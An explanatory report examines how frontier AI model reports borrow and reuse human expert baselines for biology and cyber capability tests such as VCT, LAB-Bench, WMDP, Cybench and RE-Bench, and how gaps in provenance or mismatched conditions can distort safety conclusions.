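# Third-party and reused human baselines in frontier AI model reports

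## What a human baseline does in a model report

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually publish a document with each major release that describes how they tested the model, what it could do and what safeguards they added. OpenAI and Anthropic call it a system card, xAI calls it a model card, and the general name is "model report". Some of the test results in these reports appear beside a human baseline, which is the score people reached on the test or the time they took to complete it. When a company writes that its model outperforms expert virologists, the claim depends on the human baseline as much as on the model's result, and quite often the company took that baseline from someone else instead of collecting it.

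The human baselines that matter most are those for tests of dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) says these tests aim to find out whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for example by making it easier to develop biological weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks. Members of the Forum, an industry body, define these risk areas slightly differently. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks in one of these areas, with a fixed scoring rule. Two biology benchmarks appear often: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting from a project led by the nonprofit SecureBio, and LAB-Bench, a collection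 of biology research tests from the research organisation FutureHouse.

### Why 60% means little by itself

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It argues that without a point of comparison, nobody can tell what a score of, say, 60% means for real-world risk, because the questions may be easy or close to impossible.

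The answer format alone can change a score substantially. A single-select question has one correct answer, so guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A multiple-response question requires the test-taker to mark every correct statement and no incorrect one, so someone who tosses a coin for each statement gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. Even someone who judges single statements correctly 80% of the time will get a whole six-statement question right only about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power), if the mistakes are independent. A person who scores 26% on such a test may well know the field.

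A human baseline can reveal differences in performance that a model's scores alone don't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which asks about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, and a similar 41.4% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a LAB-Bench test about errors in published ones. OpenAI also gave both tests to scientists with PhDs, 12 for the first and 19 for the second. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, well below Astra, and 54% on ProtocolQA, well above it.

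### Ruling a danger out, or in

In a safety argument, a human baseline serves as a threshold for the model's score. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices with a science degree score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the dangerous skill, and evaluators can rule that skill out. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of the skill, because the test leaves out most of what makes the real task hard, but it is a reason for more testing.

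In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies and found the same asymmetry. They considered poor performance good evidence that a model adds little risk, but called good performance "highly ambiguous". They thought VCT more informative than most tests because it concentrates on practical virology, but they were wary of concluding from any question-and-answer test that a model could help an amateur build a weapon.

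Companies mostly respond to the ambiguity with precaution. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting on Astra, and the model passed the "indicative threshold" on three of them once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model might give novices meaningful help with known threats, and kept the matching safeguards. It added that two of the three tests may have reached saturation, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats a VCT result as notable once the model reaches the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, which Anthropic counted among its reasons for thinking that the model may be able to help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. xAI made both kinds of argument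 in one paragraph of its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It named biology as its area of highest concern because the model far exceeded expert baselines, and reported that Grok 4 remained below a human professional in end-to-end cyberattacks.

Companies can set different baselines using the same experts. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on SecureBio's 36 virologists for VCT. Anthropic uses their mean score, 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the 80th-percentile score. A model that scored 25% would therefore be above the expert baseline in Anthropic's report but below it in OpenAI's.

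Some thresholds that involve experts are not human baselines. For three new tests of the more severe Critical level in biology, OpenAI set the thresholds partly from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside specialists, who gave their opinions on what score should cause worry but did not take the tests themselves.

### Third-party and carried-over baselines

The VCT scores are a third-party baseline for OpenAI and Anthropic, since SecureBio collected them and the two companies cite them. A carried-over baseline is one that a company repeats from its report on an earlier model. OpenAI recruited its own scientists for ProtocolQA, so the 54% is not third-party, but it becomes carried-over when OpenAI repeats it for another model. Anthropic's 0.221 is both third-party and carried-over.

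Repeating a human score differs from comparing a new model with an old one, though both often appear in the same chart. Anthropic also compared Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 with 0.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5. That comparison shows whether the new model improved on its predecessors, but not how it compares with virologists. McCaslin and colleagues accept scores from other models as a substitute where no human baseline exists, but they warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks unremarkable beside the last one while absolute skill keeps rising. A human baseline avoids this problem because it stays fixed, which is a large part of its value.

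A fixed human baseline can also be a drawback, because a company can rerun an old model when the test software changes, but the human score stays the same. Anthropic updated its VCT software to suit newer models and reported scores from both versions. Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order, while the virologists' score stayed at 0.221. Anthropic did not consider these small differences between versions meaningful.

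### The route of a number

The researchers who collect a human baseline know who answered the questions and under what conditions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, reports these details. The researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and checked their résumés. They allowed up to five hours for each task and paid $200 for each one finished. They also forbade AI assistance and checked for it by reviewing screenshots and comparing the answers with AI-written ones.

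Papers often omit such details. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one stated the screen resolution. The rates may differ for biology and cyber tests, but the paper that introduces a test is the first place where details of how its baseline was measured can be lost.

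Some reports compile human baselines from earlier work. Ho and Berg drew one chart of eleven biology and chemistry tests, with human baselines that they took from several earlier papers and listed in the caption. Such a chart is useful, but it shows each group of experts as a mark at a certain height, without the time limit or answer format, so experts on different tests can look interchangeable. Compilers may also mix measured scores with assumed ones. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) places a human score of 92% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, near human scores of 100% on a set of office tasks and on household chores. Nobody measured the 100% scores, which, according to the accompanying note, stand for tasks designed to be routine for people. Anyone who copies those bars without the note presents an assumption as a measured result.

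The company that writes the model report picks one statistic and sometimes adapts it. SecureBio reported a score of 30.8% at the 78th percentile, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate for the 80th. OpenAI explains this step, but a later writer who copied only "80th percentile, 31%" would present OpenAI's estimate as SecureBio's measurement.

In the next model report, the September 2026 card, Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for a detailed description of its VCT test. Someone who wants to know how the 0.221 was obtained has to find the right older card, then read SecureBio's paper, and assume that Anthropic still runs the same test the virologists took.

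### Missing provenance and poor fit

A third-party or reused baseline can have problems with its provenance or its fit. Provenance is the record of who took the test, how the researchers found them, which questions they got and under what conditions. Fit is how closely the human test matches the model's in questions, answer format, scoring, tools and time.

Suppose two companies each test a model on the same 50 multiple-response questions about cell culture, and both models score 45%. Company A reports only "experts: 30%". That figure comes from twelve cell biologists who answered the same questions with the same scoring and internet access as the model, so the comparison is sound, but readers can't tell. Company B reports that its twelve biologists scored 60%, and spends a full page on their degrees, pay and hours worked. The page also mentions that they took a single-select version of the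 test. Readers know where the 60% came from, but it shouldn't be compared with the model's 45%, because the same biologists might have scored 30% on the multiple-response version.

Company A could fix its report in an afternoon by publishing what it knows, while Company B needs new human data. The missing details in A's report shouldn't be taken as a sign of bad work. Kang and colleagues treat such omissions in the papers they audited as gaps in documentation, and allow that the original studies may have been done with care. Still, the two faults are connected in practice, because a reader who doesn't know where a baseline came from can't check whether it fits the comparison.

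A human baseline can fit a model evaluation well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts and models answered the static question sets in the same multiple-response format. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. A company can also state where its baseline stops being comparable. Anthropic has a baseline from 57 people who were told to spend no more than two to three hours on a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences. Its models had two hours in the ordinary run. In a second run, the models had 24 hours and received eight earlier attempts with their scores. The people had no earlier attempts to learn from, so Anthropic declared the second run not comparable and left the human scores off that chart.

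### Which way an error pushes

A model looks better against experts than it is if the human baseline is too low, and worse if the baseline is too high. Kang and colleagues measured how much this can matter by giving people the same image questions under different conditions. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the first condition and 6 beat those in the second.

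Short time limits, missing tools, weak incentives and experts working outside their own field all lower a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in safety reports, poorly supported test-takers can lead a company to overstate its model's risk. An easier answer format, as at Company B, and undetected help from AI both raise a baseline. So does choosing a statistic that favours the humans, though researchers may do this on purpose. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. Beating that baseline is impressive, but a model that falls short of it may still be better than most experts, which a reader who sees only the words "expert baseline" would not guess.

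For safety decisions, a human baseline that is too high is probably more dangerous than one that is too low, because it can lead developers to rule out a danger that exists. A baseline that is too low can lead them to add safeguards the model did not need, which burden legitimate users.

An error in a human baseline matters more when the model's score is close to it. On VCT, Astra scored 55.8% against OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so the expert figure would have to be almost 25 points too low to change the result. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 45.4%, with refusals counted as successes, against a baseline of 54%. If that baseline is nine points too high, Astra passed all four of OpenAI's tests instead of three. The High classification would stand either way, but if ProtocolQA had been the only test, an error of that size would have changed it.

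## How the biology baselines were made, 2024 to early 2025

The biology baselines cited most often in model reports come from four tests. Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT. On LAB-Bench, biologists scored 79% on ProtocolQA, 77% on FigQA (questions about scientific figures), and 60% on CloningScenarios (long DNA cloning problems). Experts scored 38.4% on BioLP-bench, a test of finding and correcting mistakes in laboratory protocols. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, experts scored about 61% on the biology questions and about 43% on the chemistry questions. Differences between the tests probably explain more of the spread from 22% to 79% than differences between the people who took them.

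### VCT: 22.1%

Working virologists wrote the questions. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation looked for at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. It recruited some people by email and others at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, where the project was easier to explain. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

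Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions double-blind. Non-experts also tried the questions with web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 text-only, so at least a third of the submissions were dropped. The search filter lowers the human score because it removes problems that a virologist could also have solved with a quick search. The 22.1% therefore measures how virologists do on the hard questions that remained, rather than on ordinary laboratory problems. SecureBio also excluded general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

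The baseline comes from the 36 people who took the test. Sources differ on how many virologists helped make it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the Center for AI Safety, which made the test with SecureBio, gives 57 instead of 68. Perhaps 57 counts only those whose questions were kept, but neither organisation explains the difference.

Each of the 36 virologists received questions matched to the areas where they had declared expertise. AI Frontiers adds that the experts did not write or review any of their questions, which suggests that at least some of them had worked on others in the test. The matching favours the humans, since nobody had to answer questions about areas of virology they had never worked in. It also depends on self-assessment, because SecureBio went by the methods the virologists considered their strongest.

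The virologists could use the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives the other conditions: 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from AI models or colleagues. Some of VCT's makers also worked on that study, which reports these conditions for several question sets together and adds that the experts had not seen the questions before. Banning help from colleagues makes the measurement cleaner but less like laboratory work. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recalls that troubleshooting during a PhD often meant showing pictures of cells or gels to several colleagues. The 22.1% can fairly be read as the score of virologists each working alone for at most half an hour per question.

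The experts had to mark every correct statement among four to ten, so their score leaves out a good deal of partial knowledge. In the novice study, people without a biology background scored 5.1% on VCT with the internet and up to 90 minutes per question but no AI, while the figure given for experts is 22.2%. If each question had six statements and mistakes were independent, the novices would have judged about 61% of single statements correctly and the virologists 78%, so a moderate difference in judgement would produce the fourfold difference in score.

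SecureBio describes each correct answer as the consensus of a few virologists, and it was surprised by how often individual experts failed to find it. It also noticed a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. A low human score on such a test partly measures disagreement among virologists, though the available figures don't show how large that part is.

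### How o3 came to beat 94% of virologists

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT, about twice the virologists' average, but its score covers all 322 questions, while each virologist saw only a selection. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the same questions, using only the selection that virologist saw. In this comparison, o3 scored higher than 94% of the virologists.

The published percentages all fit whole numbers of people out of 36: 34 for o3 (94%), 32 for o1 (89%), 29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (81%), 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (75%), 24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro (67%) and 19 for GPT-4o (53%). AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile, but 34 out of 36 is 94.4% and 35 out of 36 is 97.2%, so SecureBio's 94% looks like the right figure.

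"Beats 94% of virologists" means that two people in the sample did at least as well as o3. If the 36 were a random sample of virologists, a standard 95% interval for the share that o3 would beat would run from about 82% to 98%. But they were people who answered an email or stopped to talk at a conference, so the real uncertainty is wider. Beating someone by one question also counts the same in the percentage as beating them by six.

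The percentage of virologists a model beats also does not follow its overall score exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test and beat 75% of the virologists, yet SecureBio places a lower score, 30.8%, at the 78th percentile. This can happen if the virologists' specialties covered some parts of the test more heavily than others. Converting a percentile into a score, as OpenAI did when it set its threshold at 31%, therefore gives only an approximation.

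SecureBio's announcement doesn't give the number of questions each virologist answered, the virologists' pay, or a margin of error for the 22.1%. Readers can't calculate the margin themselves because that would require the individual scores.

### Is there an expert score for the text-only questions?

A company that tests a model on only the 101 questions without images needs virologists' scores on those questions for comparison. SecureBio's announcement gives only their average for the whole test, 22.1%, which includes questions with images. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, evaluated models on the text-only questions and found that o3 performed twice as well as virology experts, but the summary does not give the expert score used in that comparison. Anyone who compares a text-only result with 22.1% is therefore using the baseline for the whole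 test.

The difference could be large. If the experts got text and image questions in the same proportions as the full test, their 22.1% average could come from equal scores on both, or from 30% on text and about 18.5% on images. A model that scored 26% on the text questions would be ahead of the experts in the first case and behind them in the second. This matters mainly for claims about when models first overtook virologists, since o3 and its successors lead by so much.

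The answer format raises a similar problem. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the virologists took the harder multiple-response version, so their 22.1% score is the wrong comparison for a model tested on single-select questions.

### LAB-Bench: 79%, 77% and 60%

Unlike SecureBio, FutureHouse wanted to know whether AI could do the everyday tasks of biological research, such as reading papers, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. *LAB-Bench*, FutureHouse's 2024 announcement of the test, describes 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. FutureHouse chose that format because it did not trust models to grade free answers in most categories, but it acknowledged that the format lets models eliminate unlikely options and guess.

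Each ProtocolQA question is based on a published laboratory protocol with an error introduced, and the test-taker has to find what would fix the result. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real laboratory errors, and they point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. The human test-takers may have been able to do the same, because FutureHouse let them use any tools except AI chat tools, so they could presumably use a search engine. Some of the 79% could therefore reflect searching skill, though nothing in the announcement shows how often people found the original protocol.

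In the first round of LAB-Bench results, the humans had tools and the models did not, which FutureHouse said explained part of the human lead in categories such as database retrieval and sequence manipulation. It considered ProtocolQA and FigQA fairer in this respect because neither requires tools. Almost every model scored near chance on FigQA at the time, while people did well. Its questions often require combining several elements of one figure.

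The 60% on CloningScenarios is the least reliable of the three baselines. The test has only 41 problems, and FutureHouse expected each to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. Many of the human evaluators left them unanswered because they did not find them worth the time. When FutureHouse published the test, it warned that the baseline "may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists".

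If the evaluators skipped a quarter of the problems and scored 60% overall, they got 80% of the problems they attempted right. This assumes that unanswered problems count as wrong, which the announcement does not specify. LAB-Bench separately measures the share of correct answers among the questions someone chose to answer, which it calls precision. Readers of a report that quotes only "human experts, 60%" can't tell that the experts may have skipped problems because they lost patience, rather than because they lacked the knowledge to solve them.

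The small number of problems, 41, adds to the uncertainty. Each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way if one treats the problems as a sample of possible cloning tasks. FutureHouse also kept a fifth of LAB-Bench private to detect models that had trained on the questions, so companies using the public release test their models on about four-fifths of the original set. The announcement does not specify which part the humans answered, how many people took part, or what their qualifications and pay were.

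### BioLP-bench: 38.4%

BioLP-bench appeared in August 2024 and tests much the same skill as ProtocolQA, but without multiple-choice answers. Models find and correct mistakes in common laboratory protocols, and another model grades the result, according to LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench*. Experts averaged 38.4%, the figure xAI later used in its Grok reports.

BioLP-bench's experts were graduate students. Its author said there was no money for more senior people, and was unsure whether the students were comparable with the PhD-level scientists who took LAB-Bench. That doesn't make them a poor choice, since SecureBio required only one year of graduate research from the people who wrote VCT, and a second-year doctoral student would meet that minimum. But "expert" covers a wide range of experience, and a reader who sees only the percentages can't tell how experienced the experts were. For example, AI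 Frontiers reported that o4-mini's 34% was close to the average expert score on BioLP-bench without mentioning that the experts were students.

Experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% and 36%. Both scores were less than half as high on BioLP-bench, so it seems to be roughly twice as hard, and the lower human score need not mean that the graduate students were worse biologists.

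Other models fit that explanation less well. GPT-4o and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close on ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%, but scored 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench. The BioLP-bench paper describes this as troubling, because two tests meant to measure the same ability should agree more closely on which models have it. The mismatch also means that a human baseline from one protocol test can't replace a missing one on the other.

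BioLP-bench's free-answer format may also make human and AI scores less comparable. The model that grades the answers might score a busy student's terse note differently from a long AI-written explanation, even when both identify the same error. Comparing its marks with those of human graders on both kinds of answer would show whether it does, but no such check appears in the public descriptions of the 38.4% baseline.

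### WMDP: about 61% and 43%

A large group of academics and consultants, led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built WMDP as a public test of hazardous knowledge (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). They did so partly to let researchers check whether they had removed such knowledge from a model. The original release had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. To avoid publishing dangerous questions, the group asked about neighbouring topics and removed anything its reviewers flagged as sensitive.

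These expert checks concerned the quality and safety of the questions and did not produce the human scores that model reports cite. In their main results, Li and colleagues compare models with one another, with the 25% expected from guessing, and with GPT-4 as an upper bound. The expert scores come from a February 2025 RAND working paper by Dev and colleagues, *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*. Ho and Berg credit that paper for the human baselines on both the biology and the chemistry questions. Reed and colleagues also list it, beside the VCT and LAB-Bench papers, as a source for the human scores they added to a chart of Google's results. The two accounts agree, though they are not wholly independent, since Righetti gave Ho and Berg feedback on their article. A model report that credits the 61% or the 43% to the WMDP paper is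 therefore citing the source of the questions instead of the study in which experts answered them.

Neither account includes how many people RAND tested, how it found them or whether they could look things up. This especially makes the 43% chemistry score hard to interpret, because the RAND paper is about biological knowledge and its experts may have been mostly biologists working outside their field. If people who didn't know an answer picked one of the four options at random, a score of 43% means that they knew about 24% of the answers, and the 61% score in biology means that they knew about 48%.

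Models had passed RAND's expert biology score before RAND published it. In March 2024, Li and colleagues reported that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions and the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3%. The question set may have changed a little by the time RAND used it, since Ho and Berg count 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions in the version they discuss. Still, a safety test that treats any score above the expert level as a reason for concern would have flagged Zephyr-7B, which almost nobody considered dangerous. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz, and a language model trained on a large amount of text can do very well on such questions.

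Ellison, Lee and colleagues, who had all worked on the 2025 paper, published *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* for RAND in 2026. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about current models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real risks. It therefore hardly matters now whether experts would score 61% or 70% on WMDP's biology questions.

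### The four baselines side by side

A dash in the table marks a detail missing from SecureBio's and FutureHouse's announcements, or from the works that cite BioLP-bench and RAND's scores.

| | VCT | LAB-Bench | BioLP-bench | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 22.1% | ProtocolQA 79%, FigQA 77%, CloningScenarios 60% | 38.4% | Biology about 61%, chemistry about 43% |
| Statistic | Mean | Mean for ProtocolQA; others — | Mean | — |
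| Who collected it | SecureBio | FutureHouse | The test's author | RAND |
| People tested | 36 | — | — | — |
| Qualifications | Virologists; question writers had at least one year of graduate research | PhD-level scientists, according to BioLP-bench's author | Graduate students | — |
| Recruitment | Email and a virology conference, for question writers | — | — | — |
| Questions in the test | 322 | 2,457, including 41 CloningScenarios | — | 1,273 biology, 408 chemistry |
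| Questions per person | Matched to declared expertise; number — | — | — | — |
| Answer format | Multiple-response, 4 to 10 statements | Single-select | Free answer | Single-select, four options |
| Time per question | 15 to 30 minutes | — | — | — |
| Tools | Anything except language models and colleagues | Anything except AI chat tools | — | — |
| Pay | — | — | — | — |
| Margin of error | — | — | — | — |

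### Justen's comparison

In May 2025 Justen, who had co-written the VCT and WMDP papers, brought several of these baselines together by running 27 models on eight biology tests. The tests were the text-only part of VCT, the biology questions of WMDP, three parts of LAB-Bench including ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, and the broader knowledge tests GPQA, MMLU and PubMedQA. BioLP-bench was not included. Readers could compare all the models on the same tests, which company reports rarely allow because each company usually tests its own models with its own software.

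The human side of the comparison consisted of scores that other groups had reported. To show how far each model stood from the experts, Justen used the formula

(model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy).

A result of zero means the model matches the experts, and one means a perfect score. The formula makes tests of different difficulty easier to plot together, but the result depends heavily on the expert score, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A model that beats the experts by ten points gets 0.48 on ProtocolQA, where the experts scored 79%, but only 0.13 on VCT, where they scored 22.1%.

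An error in the baseline can therefore change a model's result considerably. On CloningScenarios, a model that scores 70% gets 0.25 if the experts' true level is 60%. If patient molecular biologists would have scored 80%, the same model gets −0.5, which puts it well below the experts instead of above them. Justen's summary omits FutureHouse's warning about that baseline and refers only to "reported expert baselines".

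The comparison kept each test's name and one human score but dropped nearly everything else in the table above. Justen did state that the models worked without tools, which makes their results more impressive on tests where the humans had tools.

Justen mainly concluded that the best models had overtaken experts on text-only VCT, GPQA's biology questions and CloningScenarios. The human baselines for two of the three are weak, because no separate text-only expert score has appeared for VCT and FutureHouse itself distrusted the CloningScenarios figure. The VCT conclusion still holds, because the matched comparison supports it and SecureBio's public dashboard now shows frontier models above its human-expert baselines. FutureHouse's announcement has no comparable check for CloningScenarios.

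A month later, Ho and Berg took four of the human baselines in their own chart from Justen's paper: those for GPQA's biology questions, MMLU's biology questions, PubMedQA, and LitQA2, a LAB-Bench test of reading the scientific literature. They cited the original LAB-Bench paper for the human scores on ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, and RAND for those on WMDP. To find out who the experts behind the four baselines were, a reader has to go through both compilations before reaching the people who tested them.

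## Human times and scores in public cyber and AI research tests, 2024 to 2026

The biology tests score both people and models as percentages. In public tests of hacking and AI research, the human baseline is more often a time or a contest ranking. To interpret these baselines, readers need to know when the clock started and how the researchers handled failed attempts.

### Cybench: the fastest team in a contest

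In a capture-the-flag contest, teams look for a weakness in a program or server and use it to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 40 puzzles from contests for professionals. The researchers rated each puzzle by its first solve time, which is how long the first team in the original contest took to find the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The contests kept different records, so the researchers worked out the times in different ways.

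| Contest | Puzzles | Teams in the contest | How Zhang and colleagues got the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest timestamp among the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, counted from the puzzle's release |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, counted from the start of the contest |
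| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Estimated from the organisers' announcements |

The HackTheBox times are probably longer than the true first solve times. A team that found a flag five hours into the contest may have spent four of those hours on other puzzles. And if the first team to solve a puzzle was one of the 4,485 that did not finish them all, its time is missing from the data.

The two HKCert times are rougher still. The organisers announced 32 minutes into the contest that ten teams had solved one puzzle, so Zhang and colleagues used 32 minutes, though the first of the ten had presumably finished earlier. For the other puzzle, MOTP, the announcement came after 4 hours and 52 minutes. The organisers had released a second wave of puzzles at the four-hour mark and had rated MOTP as easy, so the researchers assumed that it belonged to the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. If MOTP had been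 available from the start, the figure would be almost six times as high. MOTP was also the hardest puzzle that GPT-4o solved in the paper, with hints. The results table gives "52 min" without marking it as an estimate, though the paper's appendix explains it.

Even a perfectly recorded first solve time would be a poor measure of a typical professional's speed. Suppose 800 teams attempt a puzzle, half of them finish within four hours, and about two-thirds take between two and eight hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest team will probably need less than half an hour. Teams can also divide the puzzles among their members. The fastest team is therefore a much harder standard to match than the human professional to whom xAI compared Grok 4.

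The HackTheBox clock overstates how long the fastest team took, but using only the fastest team's time understates how long people generally take. The contest records don't show which effect is larger for a given puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted an objective measure of difficulty, and first solve time works well for that. Other hacking benchmarks relied on points that organisers assigned before anyone had tried the puzzles. In the 2024 tests without hints, the models solved at least once 73% of the puzzles with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none with a longer time. The times are misleading when treated as hours of work. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) puts the hardest tasks at nearly 25 hours for "human expert teams", but that figure is one team's contest time on one puzzle and may include sleep.

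Models have since saturated Cybench. Anthropic included it among the cyber tests in its 2025 system card for Claude 4. By May 2026, according to AI World, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every puzzle with 30 attempts at each, and Claude Mythos Preview had solved them all on the first attempt.

Newer contests can't easily supply a replacement human baseline, because many human teams now use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers in a 2026 HackTheBox event used AI agents. In cryptography, agents can now apply known attacks at speeds "implausible for humans", according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). A first solve time from such an event would often measure the combined performance of a team and its AI tools.

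A developer can avoid some of these problems by entering its model in the contest itself. Anthropic did so in a HackTheBox event with 161 teams, eight of them AI, where all teams had the same puzzles and the same clock. Claude was started 32 minutes late, so Anthropic adjusted the results as if it had started on time, which would have put it 22nd. The adjustment seems fair, but 22nd place is still an estimate. Anthropic also wrote that Claude is as fast as elite human teams or faster "when Claude is able to solve a cyber challenge". That comparison leaves out the puzzles Claude couldn't solve.

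### RE-Bench: sixteen attempts against one

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In one task, the test-taker has to make a training script run faster without changing its behaviour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR obtained the human scores by hiring professionals, giving them eight hours per task and telling them to score as high as they could. The professionals could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the scores may overstate what people can do unaided.

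Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with these people in November 2025. Its report gives the baseline's origin in one sentence: "Results for human performance are sourced from the original work." This is accurate and directs readers to the source, but the report omits how many people took part and that they had AI tools. It does describe the model's conditions in detail.

Google scored the model on the best of 16 two-hour attempts at each task, while each person in METR's study had one long attempt. Google ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and took the best score in each sample. If a model reaches a certain score in one run out of ten, the best of 16 runs will reach it about four times in five.

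Google could argue that it followed RE-Bench's method, which counts 16 two-hour runs as a budget of 32 hours. This is reasonable for estimating what a company could get from 32 hours of AI labour, since a company can run many copies and keep the best result. Google used the average instead for the one task in which the model can't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best run. The human equivalent of the 32-hour budget would be the best of four eight-hour attempts, but the chart's caption does not specify whether the human results combine four attempts or show single ones.

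Google also left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, so its overall result is not comparable with a human average for all seven. None of this undermines Google's conclusion, because even with the advantage of counting the best of 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro fell well short of the score at which Google would have investigated further.

In the same report, Google writes that outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro quicker at some cyber tasks "compared to human baselines", but it doesn't give the times or describe the people.

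### METR's task lengths

Kwa and colleagues also used human times to put models on a single scale. Their measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. They fit the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts the result into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If METR had measured every human time as twice as long, every model's horizon would double as well.

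The original study had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from a collection called HCAST, seven were the RE-Bench tasks, and 66 were single steps that take a few seconds, which METR's own staff timed. For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. In total, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

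METR did not count many of the longer attempts. The paper's main text lists 286 successes in 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, while its appendix lists 286 successes in about 460 attempts on HCAST alone. The extra attempts in the main text are probably from RE-Bench, which had no pass mark. If so, METR set aside about 38% of the HCAST attempts because the person failed or broke a rule, for instance by using a forbidden AI tool. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times. Researchers estimated times for the 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time, partly from looser trial runs and similar tasks.

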